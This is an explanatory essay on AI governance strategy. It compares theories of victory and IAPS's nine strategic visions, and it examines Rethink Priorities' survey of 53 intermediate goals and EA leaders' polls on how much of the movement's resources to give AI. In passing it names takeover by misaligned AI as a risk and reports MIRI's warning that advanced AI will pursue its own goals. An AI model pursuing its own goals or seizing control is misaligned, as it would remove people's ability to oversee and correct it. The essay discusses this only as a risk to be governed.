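States ended up with mutually assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Convergence Analysis doesn't accept this as existential security, since it protects people only as long as nuclear powers behave rationally. One reader of its post suggested a similar outcome for AI, with a few powers that get along or deter each other, and another replied that such a truce was unlikely to last as machines became more intelligent. Excluding a balance of power makes sense for someone who requires security that lasts centuries, but less sense for a funder planning for the next five years, because governments may well try to preserve a balance whether or not it is secure.

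Convergence Analysis suggests that people without a preferred theory of victory choose interventions that support several theories. Examples include raising public awareness of AI risk and strengthening AI governance organisations. If few such interventions exist, it may be better to focus entirely on one theory or a small group of compatible ones.

### The nine strategic visions

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance* gives a longer list, which does take the balance of power into account. Delaney and Kostylew wrote the report with Oliver Guest and Peter Wildeford for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS last changed the report's web page on 29 January 2026, and the report most likely came out in the second half of that month, judging by its place in IAPS's list of publications. Its judgments about what is feasible therefore predate the US-China talks on AI and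 the companies' commitments to embedded evaluators.

Delaney and colleagues use "strategic vision" to mean a high-level view of how to get through the transition to a world with powerful AI systems, which is much the same as a theory of victory. Their nine visions differ in what governments do and how deeply they intervene, how centralised AI development is, and how states with powerful AI deal with each other.

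They judge each vision against three risks: takeover by powerful misaligned AI, war resulting from competition over AI, and AI-enabled concentration of power in a small group. An analyst who considered only misalignment would rate a single national project too highly. With no domestic rivals, such a project might have time to be careful, which lowers the risk of misalignment. But it could also give a few officials or executives the means to seize power, and give another state a reason to attack before the project succeeds.

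Delaney and colleagues use colours to rate each vision's feasibility and its effects on the main risks, and describe the ratings as subjective. Red means low feasibility or high risk, green means high feasibility or low risk, and yellow is in between. The colours make the nine visions easy to compare but are a poor basis for choosing one. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a vision that would cut it to 2% but has a 10% chance of being realised lowers the risk by an expected 1.8 percentage points. A vision that would cut it to 17% and has a 50% chance of being realised lowers it by an expected 1.5 points. The first would probably be rated red for feasibility and green for risk, and the second yellow throughout, so readers couldn't tell from the colours which one lowers the expected risk more.

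The report's cruxes are empirical uncertainties that affect how achievable and desirable the visions are. A person's views on the cruxes lead them to a vision, which in turn leads to policy objectives. One crux is the pace of AI progress, since fast progress makes a moratorium less feasible, along with any vision that depends on new institutions.

The summary's other crux is how geopolitically transformative AI will be. If AI gives its owner a decisive military advantage, a lead is more valuable to the country that has it and more threatening to others. Rivals might then threaten to sabotage an AI project with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. IAPS also published a memo by Delaney on this form of deterrence. If AI is closer to an ordinary industrial technology, states have less reason to race or attack each other over it. Evidence can in principle settle both cruxes, but proof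 of a decisive military advantage may come only after one country has it.

The central result of Delaney and colleagues' report is that improving cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in almost all of the report's visions, whereas increasing the US lead over China looks less valuable in visions based on preserving an international balance of power.

Supporters of all three strategies want better security against model theft. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead needs to stop China from stealing American models. A supporter of a moratorium worries that a stolen model could spread outside the agreement, and a supporter of decentralised defence doesn't want criminals to get the strongest systems. By contrast, the value of a US lead depends on how China reacts. A comfortable lead might let American developers slow down without losing, but it might also convince China that it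 faces permanent domination unless it catches up or intervenes.

### How to read a robust goal from a table

A robust goal is worth pursuing under many different strategies. The table scores three goals under four strategies, from −3 for very harmful to +3 for essential. The numbers are invented, and the columns are simplified strategies, not the nine visions of Delaney and colleagues. The first two rows are consistent with their findings.

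| Goal | Moratorium | US-led project | Balance of power | Defensive acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better security at AI developers | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Wider US lead over China | −1 | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Verifiable limits on training | +3 | −1 | +2 | 0 |

A goal is robust if its row is positive almost everywhere and harmful nowhere. Only better security qualifies. A wider US lead is the best of the three goals for a US-led project, but it does harm under a moratorium or a balance of power. Verifiable limits are essential to a moratorium but hinder a US-led project.

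If the world is equally likely to follow each strategy, the average scores are 1.25 for security, 1.0 for verifiable limits and 0.25 for the US lead. Security scores highest even though it isn't essential to any of the strategies. If one strategy is more likely and the others are equally likely, verifiable limits overtake security once the probability of the moratorium exceeds one third. The US lead overtakes security only when the probability of the US-led project exceeds 62.5%. A robust goal therefore suits people who are unsure which strategy the world will follow, or who must agree on a goal with colleagues who favour other strategies. Someone who is confident about the strategy can often do better by choosing a goal that suits it.

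Policy analysts outside this small field use similar methods. RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* sets out six archetypal strategies and ends with several "no-regret" steps. *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), recommends twenty policy options for Europe that perform well in all five of its scenarios. CFG also rated each option for urgency, political tractability and difficulty. But it used the same scenarios to find and test the options, so passing the test is weaker evidence than it would be if someone else had chosen the scenarios.

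Scenarios describe what might happen regardless of what the planner wants, such as very fast AI progress, while visions describe what people try to bring about. A goal that is useful under every vision can still fail if AI progresses too fast for anyone to achieve it. Ideally an analyst would test each goal against both, but the number of combinations grows quickly. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* notes that people can reason through a small number of scenarios but need more complicated methods for a large number. Five uncertain features of the world with three possible values each give 243 scenarios, and combining those with nine visions gives 2,187 cases.

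### Where the method can go wrong

The ratings in the IAPS report are the judgments of its four authors, and other specialists might choose different colours. A single assumption can change a result. In the table above, security scores +1 under a balance of power. If that balance rests on each state's ability to hack into and sabotage the other's most dangerous AI project, strong security would weaken the deterrent, and its score might fall below zero. The overall effect is uncertain, because security would still stop theft by criminals. But the value of security, which had looked safe under every strategy, would then depend on how well states can deter each other without hacking.

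People who agree on a goal may also disagree about what it involves. Specialists who all want better cybersecurity may differ on whether a company should be able to keep out its own government. Strict secrecy could make it harder for outside evaluators to see what a developer is doing, which would worry anyone relying on those evaluators to enforce a slower pace.

A robust goal, meaning one that is acceptable under every strategy, can still fail to be decisive for any of them. Suppose a moratorium succeeds only if states can verify it and developers can prevent theft, with independent chances of 20% and 80%. The chance of both is then 16%. Raising the chance of preventing theft to 90% increases this to 18%, while raising the chance of verification to 40% doubles it to 32%. A funder who supports only robust goals may therefore neglect the goal that would most improve each strategy's chance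 of success. How much this matters also depends on cost, since the larger improvement may be much more expensive.

Robustness has little appeal for someone who thinks only one of the strategies could succeed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, takes roughly this position. Its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers four scenarios and finds only one acceptable. It warns that advanced AI systems will probably have their own goals, so trying to gain a decisive advantage with them may be a fundamentally flawed strategy for a country. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to give weight to a goal's benefits under a US-led project. MIRI's approach may achieve nothing if its preferred scenario proves unattainable, while a search for robust goals may spread effort over strategies that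 were never going to work. Choosing between the two approaches requires an estimate of how likely each strategy is to succeed, which can't be obtained by counting the visions that favour a goal.

The results also depend on which visions an analyst lists. Convergence Analysis's three strategies don't include a balance of power, so the main reason Delaney and colleagues give for doubting the value of a US lead would not have come up. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* covers AI helpers, autonomous AIs, greatly enhanced human brains and not building TAI at all. Analysts would consider brain research as an intermediate goal only if their list included enhanced brains. In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh starts with criteria for a good plan, including safe and secure development and low geopolitical instability. An analyst who gave stability less weight would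 see fewer drawbacks in a wide American lead.

Splitting or merging strategies also changes the result. In the table above, a wider US lead is desirable under two of the four strategies. If an analyst divides the US-led project into three versions, one run by the government, one by a company and one by an alliance, and the lead helps all three, it becomes desirable under four of six, even though nothing in the world has changed. Assigning a probability to each strategy avoids this problem, because the three versions must share the probability of the original.

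In July 2026, about six months after the IAPS report, the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but wants the world to be ready when it comes. A delay of this length would make some goals more valuable than they are under either a race or a permanent ban. For instance, inspectors would need equipment that works for more than a decade, and developers would have to protect their models for as long.

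A more basic objection is that all these lists come from people with similar concerns, so a goal that is robust across nine visions from one community may not be robust across the views of everyone whose cooperation it needs. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the narratives of people worried about existential risk with those of accelerationists, who want faster progress, and of critical scholars. It argues that such narratives rest on their own assumptions about risk and can narrow the range of policies that governments consider. For example, a critic mainly concerned about the power of large technology companies might find better security at AI developers reasonable, but would probably rank it well below competition policy or public oversight.

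Newcomers to the field already learn from the IAPS list. BlueDot's *Unit 3*, part of a course on AI governance, lists the IAPS report among its main resources and Convergence Analysis's post as optional reading. Students who learn the same set of visions may later give similar survey answers, partly because they are choosing from the same list.

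## The Rethink Priorities survey of 53 goals

Max Räuker and Michael Aird of Rethink Priorities drew up a list of 53 goals and asked specialists how they would feel about money going to each one. Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey. In October and November 2022, Räuker and Aird sent the questionnaire to 229 people they had reason to believe knew about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) responded. Rethink Priorities announced the survey on 17 March 2023 but left the findings out of the announcement.

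For such a small field, 107 respondents is a lot. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 podcast episode, Aird very roughly estimated that 100 people worked professionally on AI governance out of concern about existential risk, and another 300 worked on technical AI safety. If these estimates are about right, Räuker and Aird invited more than twice as many people as worked in the field, so many of the 229 people invited probably had another main job, such as technical research or grantmaking. The announcement doesn't break down the respondents by role or employer.

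### What the questionnaire covered

Paraphrased, the questions dealt with five subjects:

| Subject | Question | What the answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of victory | What main plan would you propose for managing transformative AI with lasting good results? | The strategy behind a person's ratings |
| 53 candidate goals | How would you feel about funding going to this goal? | A comparison of many goals on the same terms |
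| Further goals | Which other intermediate goals would you suggest? | Ideas missing from the list |
| Risk | How high is the risk of existential catastrophe from AI? | How much the respondent thinks is at stake |
| Timelines | When do you expect transformative AI? | How long a project has to pay off |

Räuker and Aird defined an intermediate goal as one "for reducing extreme AI risk", which gave respondents a narrow standard. Fairer hiring software, for example, may be worth funding, but it would count only if it also made an extreme outcome less likely. The question about theories of victory concerned how humanity could "plausibly" manage the technology, so even a pessimist could describe a plan without predicting that anyone would carry it out.

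Answers to the question about risk are hard to interpret because people who give the same probability can disagree about whether anything would reduce it. On Hear This Idea, Aird put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about 25%, a figure he said he had mostly taken from other people. He added that such a number combines possible worlds where things will go well whatever anyone does with others where alignment is so difficult, or relations between the United States and China so bad, that little can help. Suppose one respondent thinks there is a 25% chance that humanity is already doomed and a 75% chance that it is already safe, while another thinks good work could lower the risk from 25% to 20%. Both would answer 25%, but the first would have no reason to fund any of the 53 goals as a way of preventing catastrophe.

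People can also report one timeline and plan around another. Aird's best guess was a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, but he said he acted somewhat as if there were a 50% chance by 2030. He did this because he thought his career would matter more if AI came early, since fewer people would have had time to prepare and the danger would probably be greater. Someone who thinks this way might give a fairly low rating to a treaty that takes twelve years to negotiate, even if their reported timeline leaves enough time for it.

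Respondents had 53 goals to rate. Even at half a minute per goal, which is quick for judging whether something would help to prevent a catastrophe, the ratings alone would take about 26 minutes. The ratings for most goals therefore probably record opinions that respondents already held.

### What a question about funding measures

AI Impacts considered the funding ratings the most important part of the survey, because they give direct evidence about how funders could better promote AI safety. The ratings don't directly measure how important each goal is.

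Suppose a treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and better security training at AI companies would cut it by 1 point. Suppose also that another $1 million would raise the treaty's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points and the training's by 2 points. Spending the money on the treaty would lower the risk by an expected 5 × 0.001 = 0.005 points, and spending it on training would lower the risk by an expected 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 points. On these invented figures, the treaty is five times as important, but the money would do four times as much good if spent on training.

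This makes Räuker and Aird's question close to a marginal one, though as the announcement describes it, respondents considered each goal separately and had no fixed budget to divide. A respondent could therefore welcome funding for all 53. GovAI's 2023 survey, by Schuett and colleagues, shows that this can easily happen. GovAI's *New Survey* explains that participants rated 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and could also answer "I don't know". On average, they agreed with every statement. Respondents can agree that a company should do something without giving anything up or deciding whether the company should do it before something else. A question about funding at least brings to mind that the money could be spent elsewhere.

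Respondents may give a goal a low funding rating because they think it is harmful, it is hopeless, it already has enough money, or governments rather than philanthropists should pay for it. Someone who thinks a goal is harmful wants nobody to pursue it, whereas someone who thinks it has enough money may be glad that others are pursuing it. A funder deciding whether to drop a programme would need to know why respondents rated its goal low.

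Averages can also hide disagreement. If 50 people strongly favour funding a goal and 50 strongly oppose it, the average is the same as if all 100 were indifferent. The difference matters to a funder worried about doing harm, because indifference suggests that the money might be wasted, while a split suggests that half of the specialists either see a danger the others have missed or believe in one that doesn't exist. To use the ratings well, a funder has to look at how the answers were spread.

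### What is public and what is not

The announcement gives the number of people invited and the number who responded, the subjects of the questions, the definition of an intermediate goal and the survey's purposes. It contains no rankings or average ratings. The summary of results is in a Google Drive folder, and Rethink Priorities expects readers to follow a policy in the section "About sharing information from this report".

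At first, readers had to request access to the folder. One asked under the announcement why the findings weren't in the post, and another, who had looked through the folder, replied that the reasons were in the report. In July 2023 Aird wrote that he had approved every request, generally within 24 hours, and that anyone with the link could now open the folder. He said he made the change because his sense of the risks and benefits had shifted, and because the folder had apparently reached the limit on how many people it could be shared with individually. He didn't specify the risks in the comment. The sharing policy stayed in force, so access to the folder doesn't by itself give readers permission to repeat what is in it. The survey page on the Rethink Priorities website still has instructions to request access.

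Restricted results were not unusual for Rethink Priorities, which reported that it had left much of its commissioned work from 2022 unpublished, particularly in global health and AI governance. It described itself as partly a consultancy that did commissioned work for organisations aligned with effective altruism. Clients can act on confidential reports that outsiders have no way to check.

Aird discussed the survey's results on the podcast Hear This Idea. He said respondents put a 50% chance on transformative AI by roughly 2042, whereas the corresponding date in a large survey of machine-learning researchers was about 2060. He warned that such figures need many caveats and called the machine-learning results questionable. Still, the gap suggests that the people Räuker and Aird polled expected less time to prepare than AI researchers in general. Shorter timelines would tend to favour goals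 that can be reached quickly, but the gap doesn't show which goals respondents preferred.

The announcement and the date of 2042 don't show whether respondents rated compute governance above developer coordination or international agreements. Rethink Priorities' later actions don't establish a ranking either. In mid-2023, for instance, it was hiring a compute governance researcher, but the podcast's hosts said this was because opportunities to influence policy on computing were open or likely to open soon, and decision-makers were asking for the team's work. Both reasons could be true wherever compute governance ranked in the survey.

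### Use, and how the answers have aged

People have used the survey partly as an introduction to AI governance. A reader exploring the field commented on Rethink Priorities' LessWrong announcement that the list of goals and the responses were a valuable compilation, and that it had shown how many different things there were to work on. The survey's co-author replied that it could serve as a "201 level" overview for people who already know the basics, and that two training programmes for people entering AI governance or related work had put the report on their reading lists or curricula. AI Impacts listed the survey fourth among its seven favourite pieces of research from the first part of 2023, saying it addressed perhaps the most important question in AI strategy, which is what intermediate goals to pursue.

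In the same reply, the co-author acknowledged that the survey predated ChatGPT and that later readers might notice "odd omissions". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, as the survey period was ending, and GPT-4 three days before the announcement. The co-author said that these and other events had greatly changed what work needed to be done, partly by opening opportunities to influence policy. When the respondents answered the survey, few politicians were paying attention to advanced AI.

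Funding ratings probably go out of date faster than judgments of importance. In the example above, the treaty was a poor use of $1 million because the money would raise its chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points. If public alarm made governments ten times as receptive, the same $1 million would raise that chance by 1 point and lower the risk by an expected 0.05 points. The treaty would then be two and a half times as good a use of the money as security training, even though its importance hadn't changed. New money from other sources could lower a goal's funding rating by making further grants less useful.

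Respondents had at most a few weeks to take account of the first US chip controls, issued in October 2022, and could not have known about the later rounds, the talks with China or the companies' promises on embedded evaluators. Their theories of victory may be less dated, since the choice between a race and an agreement remains much the same, although someone might now prefer a plan that seemed too far-fetched to write down in 2022.

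The co-author said the team would "perhaps" run a follow-up in a year or two, but Rethink Priorities appears not to have published one. Its AI governance department became a separate think tank, IAPS, in 2023, according to Impala's profile *Rethink Priorities*. A report on strategic visions by Delaney and colleagues at IAPS covers many of the same questions, but it is an analysis by four people and doesn't repeat the survey. Without a repeat, nobody can measure how the opinions of the original 107 respondents changed after ChatGPT.

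### The case against polling for goals

A more basic objection is that a poll, however recent, is the wrong way to look for goals. It appeared in the comments on *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance*, johnswentworth's December 2023 LessWrong post. A reader asked about the value of broader strategic research, including research on which intermediate goals to aim for, and a critic replied that there was room for valuable work on that question but that a survey was not the way to do it.

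The critic would start with an end goal, such as not dying because of AI, and reason backwards to what has to happen first. Researchers would then look for flaws in the resulting ideas, identify the main barriers and find out what options exist. The purpose would be to discover valuable goals and obstacles that nobody had thought of. Asking specialists to rate 53 known goals can't uncover new goals or obstacles the specialists have missed. The critic also doubted that full-time strategy research usually produced more of value than a few evenings' work, even if the output looked more professional.

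Johnswentworth's post is a good example of reasoning backwards. It starts from the problem that a company may deploy a dangerous AI system because doing so is profitable. Safety tests wouldn't be enough, since the company might adjust the system until it passed and release it anyway. Having to pay for the damage would give the company a reason to accept a bad result, so legal liability becomes an intermediate goal. To achieve it, johnswentworth proposed an organisation that would find people harmed by AI, supply them with lawyers and choose promising test cases, such as those of people harmed by a chatbot's false statements or a politician shown in faked videos. A funding rating can't show how to get from the final aim to something a person could start the next day, as this reasoning does.

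Readers soon questioned links in this chain. One worried that lawsuits would override the question of what is actually safe when people made decisions about safety. Another expected companies to lobby, with more money and skill than safety advocates, to keep liability from growing to cover global catastrophes. Others thought that some of the suits were unreasonable, much like holding car manufacturers responsible for drunk drivers. Johnswentworth replied, among other things, that companies whose products do more good than harm could pay the damages and still make money, and that public fear of AI might defeat the lobbyists. Whether or not the objections were right, he needed other people to find them. A survey of specialists can help find doubtful links in many chains at once, though it will usually show only that people doubt a goal, and learning why will take a later interview.

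Reasoning backward can also lead people to discard a useful goal too early. The critic saw little reason to care how much computing power Chinese developers would have, reasoning that a legal strategy would need China's agreement anyway. But inspectors can't verify limits on training without knowing roughly how many chips each side has, which is why Marsh wants a registry. Someone who had worked on verification might have pointed this out immediately.

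### What the authors wanted from it

Rethink Priorities said the survey was meant to broaden people's options, help them weigh goals and direct further study. Räuker and Aird never claimed that a vote could settle which goals were best. The critic's objection is stronger against some of these purposes than others.

The survey can broaden people's options even if the respondents are poor judges. A funder who has considered only twenty goals will learn of others from a list of 53. The questionnaire also invited respondents to add their own. Suppose a good goal is missing from the list and each specialist independently has a 2% chance of suggesting it. The chance that at least one of 107 will do so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁷, or about 88%. This helps to find ideas that a few people have already had, but not goals that would become apparent only after a year's research, which the critic most wanted to find.

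The ratings can also guide further research even if they are incorrect. If specialists are split over a goal, someone should find out why, and could start with the theory of victory each person gave. The critic's method reveals such disputes only after other people object to its results.

The objection is strongest against using the ratings to decide where to put money. A rating adds little if the respondent has never worked through how the goal would reduce risk, and a hundred such ratings may add little more if everyone has read the same few posts. But ratings carry useful information about harm because of the "unilateralist's curse", which Aird described on Hear This Idea. Suppose ten well-meaning people can each carry out a harmful project, and one person going ahead would do as much damage as all ten. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking the project good, the chance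 that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so the damage is likely even though nearly everyone judges correctly.

Aird's remedy was to talk to others who might take the same step, including people who tend to worry. Asking 107 specialists how they would feel about funding a goal applies this precaution on a larger scale. In the example, a person who went ahead only if most of the ten approved would make the mistake far less than 1% of the time. Real specialists influence each other, so their errors are not independent and the protection is weaker, but it would still be important for a funder to know if half the field considered a favourite project dangerous.

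The critic did accept that surveys can create common knowledge, which exists when people know something, know that others know it, and so on. Common knowledge can change what people do. For example, an official who privately favours a treaty may speak up on learning that most colleagues favour it too and that they all know this. There may have been good reasons for the survey's sharing policy, but it reduced this benefit. A funder who has read the folder can't be sure that a colleague has, and neither can assume that they are free to discuss the numbers in public.

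Aird's team did research as well as polling. On the podcast he described a database the team was building of policies that might reduce AI risk and that the US government might be able to carry out within five to ten years. He found it odd that nobody had made one before. The team had also organised a conference where researchers and practitioners discussed theories of victory and intermediate goals. The database closely resembles the survey of available options that the critic recommended, and it can supply goals for a later questionnaire. Researchers could then ask respondents whether they would fund each goal and also whether the doubtful link in the chain leading to it would hold, such as whether liability would really stop a profitable release.

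## Polls of community leaders from 2019 to 2024

Rethink Priorities polled people who knew about AI governance, but another series of polls went mainly to people who run effective altruism's own organisations. Most of these respondents are not governance specialists, but they influence how much of the movement's money and labour goes to AI, and whom it recruits. These leaders have met nearly every year since 2016. The meeting became the Coordination Forum in 2020 and the Meta Coordination Forum in 2022, according to *Leaders Forum*, a wiki entry on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum. "Meta" refers to work on the movement itself, such as recruitment and grantmaking, as opposed to "direct" work on a problem in the world. Organisers poll the attendees each time but have published only some of the results.

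| Poll | Who received it | Answers | Proposed share of EA resources for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders Forum, mid-2019 | 56 invitees | 33 | About 30% on average |
| MCF pre-event poll, August 2023 | 45 invitees | 41 | 47% on average |
| Open community survey, September 2023 | Any reader of a forum post | 36 | No figure |
| AI safety experts, 2023 | 54 specialists | 19 | From about 20% to about 100% |
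| MCF talent survey, 2024 | About 40 attendees | 25 | 26.8% on average |

The organisers asked how much should go to AI, which skills were scarce and how fast to spend. Unlike Rethink Priorities, they never asked anyone to rate a list of governance goals, so readers have to infer any conclusion about intermediate goals from the answers.

### The 2019 forum and its guest list

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the meeting, wrote the 2019 questionnaire with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Six of the 33 respondents worked at Open Philanthropy, four at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, three each at CEA and 80,000 Hours, and one each at DeepMind and MIRI.

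Respondents said how they would divide the movement's resources among causes over the next five years. These resources included some of Open Philanthropy's funding, possible gifts from other large donors, and the labour and influence of the thousand or so most engaged people. On average, respondents gave 54.3% to long-term causes, 23.5% to near-term ones such as global health and farm animal welfare, and 20.3% to meta work. AI received about 30% of the total, including 18% for work that would matter most if timelines were short.

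When CEA asked how likely it was that some neglected cause deserved more than 20% of EA resources, the 25 people who answered gave an average of 42.6%. Several leaders worried about the movement's commitment to AI. One thought the bet on AI would probably come to nothing, and others mentioned overfunding.

Readers objected to the choice of invitees. One estimated that about half the respondents worked in London and 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area, and said that groups focused on global poverty were largely missing. The same reader listed seven organisations that they thought should have been included, and CEA replied that it had invited people from three of them. Rethink Priorities, which ran the 2024 poll, was not one of the three, although CEA had invited its staff in earlier years.

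Leaving out a few people can noticeably change the average in a group this small. If CEA had also polled 11 people who would each give AI 10%, the average would have been (33 × 30 + 11 × 10) / 44 = 25% instead of 30%.

Max Dalton, who directed CEA, largely accepted the criticism. Three staff members had voted on a long list of names, and he expected that their networks and assumptions had biased the result. He thought "Leaders Forum" was probably a misleading name for people whom CEA staff had found it useful to bring together. He also said that CEA had pushed longtermism in "somewhat underhand ways" in the past. He tentatively suggested paying an independent contractor to find and poll people who had spent more than two years working full-time on comparing causes. This would select people for what they had studied rather than the position they held, but Dalton expected it would be hard to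 define such work and to search beyond familiar networks. One respondent had earlier made the same complaint about 80,000 Hours' *Survey of leaders in the EA community*, which reported a poll from the 2017 forum.

80,000 Hours later defended the leaders with data from the 2019 EA Survey, an open questionnaire with about 2,500 respondents. *New data suggests the leaders' priorities represent the core* compares the forum's average allocation with the top causes of the movement's most engaged members. Of these members, 48% chose a long-term cause, 28% meta work and 24% a near-term cause, close to the leaders' 54%, 20% and 24%. About 450 respondents placed themselves in this most engaged group, which 80,000 Hours estimated at roughly 1,000 people in total. Less engaged respondents differed much more from the leaders, and their most popular causes were global poverty and climate change.

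The match is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks because the two groups answered different questions. If 60% of members consider AI the top cause and would give it 40% of resources, while the others would give it 20%, the members' average allocation is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 20 = 32%, just over half the share who put AI first. The two groups could therefore report similar percentages while holding quite different views about how to divide resources. Readers also pointed out that the most engaged members might agree with the leaders partly because people who disliked the emphasis on the long term had left or become less active. David Moss of Rethink Priorities replied with figures showing that many people had switched to long-term causes and that the views of EA Forum members had been fairly stable since 2017, but he could not rule out earlier departures.

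### The August 2023 poll

By 2023 ChatGPT had drawn public attention to AI, and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor, had damaged trust in the movement. CEA wanted the forum's guests to reconsider their plans in light of both. In CEA's *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023), the organisers said they had aimed for a group roughly representative of current meta work. A reader counted only one attendee who worked mainly on animal advocacy. Another replied that almost no attendees did meta work for a single cause, and that CEA had also left out many people who did meta work for AI safety.

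Most guests filled in the questionnaire in early August, and 41 of the 45 who received it responded. The 38 who answered the allocation question allocated an average of 47% of the movement's resources to reducing existential risk from AI. They gave 14% to people alive today, 12% each to animals and pandemic risks, 9% to other work on the long-term future, and 7% to other existential risks. The standard deviation for AI was 18 percentage points, so if the answers followed a bell curve, about two-thirds were between 29% and 65%.

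Respondents also divided resources by type of work, giving 68% to direct work, 23% to building communities and fields, and 8% to comparing causes. Five of them found some activities hard to classify. AI policy advocacy, for example, could count as direct work on AI safety or as field-building, so the figures don't show how much the leaders would have given to it.

Their written suggestions came closer to naming particular goals. One leader wanted a public policy institution that would openly make the case about existential risk. Another wanted to know how much British and European AI policy mattered for the risk compared with American policy. Three people worried that EA resources were shifting too far towards AI safety, and others listed trusting AI companies too much and trying to shape policy without being open about it as possible mistakes. CEA did not ask the group to judge these ideas,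 so some may have had only one supporter. Some respondents also felt rushed because the questionnaire took longer than the 30 minutes CEA had told them to expect.

### Deference to the main funder

In a separate anonymous questionnaire, CEA asked the same 45 people how much their organisation ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy when setting priorities. The 23 who responded gave an average of 4.4 on a scale from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). The average for deference to CEA was 2.1.

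This matters for anyone who reads the other results as 41 separate judgments. Suppose that 41 people each estimate how much should go to AI and that their errors are independent. When one person guesses too high, another is likely to guess too low, so the average is more accurate than a typical individual answer. If they all start from the same funder's estimate, they share its errors, and averaging cannot remove them. When the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, the average of n answers is only as accurate as the average of this many independent answers:

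n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between answers is 0.2, 41 answers provide as much information as 41 / (1 + 40 × 0.2), or about 4.6, independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces the equivalent number to about 14. At 0.2, a thousand answers would still provide less information than five independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation between these leaders' answers, so these figures only illustrate how quickly shared sources can make a poll less informative.

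If Open Philanthropy's staff have studied a question for longer, an organisation may make better decisions by deferring to them. But agreement that comes from deference adds little evidence that Open Philanthropy is right. The funder also risks circular reasoning if it looks to the field for guidance on what to support, because it may hear its own earlier conclusions and mistake them for confirmation.

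The score of 4.4 is limited evidence of this. CEA asked about organisations' priorities, and a manager may follow a funder's wishes at work but privately disagree, and say so in a poll. Michel (2023), one of the organisers, also described the forum in *Michel's quick takes* as a meeting for senior staff at places such as CEA, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy's own team for building up work on global catastrophic risks. If four of the 23 worked for Open Philanthropy and answered 7, the other 19 would have averaged only about 3.9. Still, three leaders separately listed overreliance on Open Philanthropy among the movement's possible mistakes.

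### The open community survey

In September 2023 CEA invited anyone who read its announcement to answer many of the same questions, and 36 people did. Michel later wrote that they probably did not represent the community and that he wished the organisers had publicised the survey more. People who answer an open call about a private meeting are also more likely than most to have a complaint about how the movement is run.

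Both groups rated the statement that the movement should focus more on building particular fields, such as AI safety, than on building EA. Leaders averaged 4.7 on a seven-point scale and community respondents 4.1, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Neither group was close to consensus, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.6. This matters for AI governance because field-building can recruit officials, lawyers and engineers who have no interest in EA, while movement-building is aimed at people who might later choose to work on AI.

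In their written answers, seven community respondents wanted AI safety and EA to remain distinct. Five worried that a close association would make outsiders suspicious, which could hinder policy advocacy. Some said that nobody was coordinating the training and recruitment of people for AI safety and governance. Several questioned Open Philanthropy's influence and wanted other large funders. Some of the leaders at the meeting had the same worry.

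In *Community Polls for the Community*, Aldred (2025) later put the questions from the leaders' forum to EA Forum readers. Aldred advised them to vote before looking at the leaders' results, which makes the comparison more useful. Most of the polls closed within about two days because of a mistake in the settings.

### Spend now or keep a steady pace

The forum's organisers asked 54 specialists for advice on AI specifically, and 19 responded. The specialists worked at AI companies, research groups and funders, including OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, GovAI and Open Philanthropy. CEA advised readers to treat the results as the views of experts its experienced staff know well, because neither the invitations nor the responses were a fair sample of the field.

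The organisers asked whether the next one or two years were so important that the field should sprint, for instance by spending its resources quickly, or whether it should pace itself because its influence would remain as high for five to ten years. About eight respondents favoured pacing. About five thought the next few months were critical for policy, and another four or five thought the next one or two years were critical for the whole field.

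Those who wanted to move fast cited short timelines, the approaching British AI summit and American election, and the chance to set the terms of a new debate. They also expected more resources later, which reduces the need to save them now. Those who preferred to wait expected AI to develop more gradually and further opportunities to influence governments to arise. They also thought the field was immature and that some interventions would become easier with time.

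Much of this dispute depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money diminishes and how soon the opportunity will disappear. Suppose a funder has 100 units of money and the benefit from each year's spending is the square root of the amount. Spending everything at once produces √100 = 10 units of benefit. Spending 20 a year for five years produces 5 × √20, or 22.4, because each year's money goes only to the best projects. If there is a 20% chance each year that the opportunity closes for good, the expected benefit of the five-year plan falls to 15, which is still better than spending everything at once. Spending everything at once is the better plan only if the chance of closure exceeds about 42% a year.

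These figures depend on returns falling steeply. If every unit of money did equal good, spending 100 at once would produce 100 units of benefit, while spending it over five years with the same 20% risk would produce an expected 67. A funder with a long queue of good projects should therefore be much more willing to spend quickly than one struggling to find any.

Both sides could be right about different kinds of work. Advice to officials before a summit loses most of its value afterwards, whereas training a doctoral student takes years, however urgent the problem. The experts who predicted further policy openings were correct, since the US-China talks and the 2026 chip rule both came later. This doesn't show whether spending more in 2023 would have achieved more than spending the same amount later.

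CEA also asked the experts what percentage of EA resources should go to AI safety over the next one or two years, telling them to assume the current share was 30%. Direct answers ranged from about 20% to about 100%, and the assumed share probably influenced some of them. One person expected "more than 30%" to be right and suggested 50%. Another suggested about 25% because the field's current use of extra resources seemed unexciting, but added that this might be too low if better uses existed. A third, who had very short timelines, could imagine anything from somewhat less than the current amount to everything, partly because people who are good at one cause can't always switch to another.

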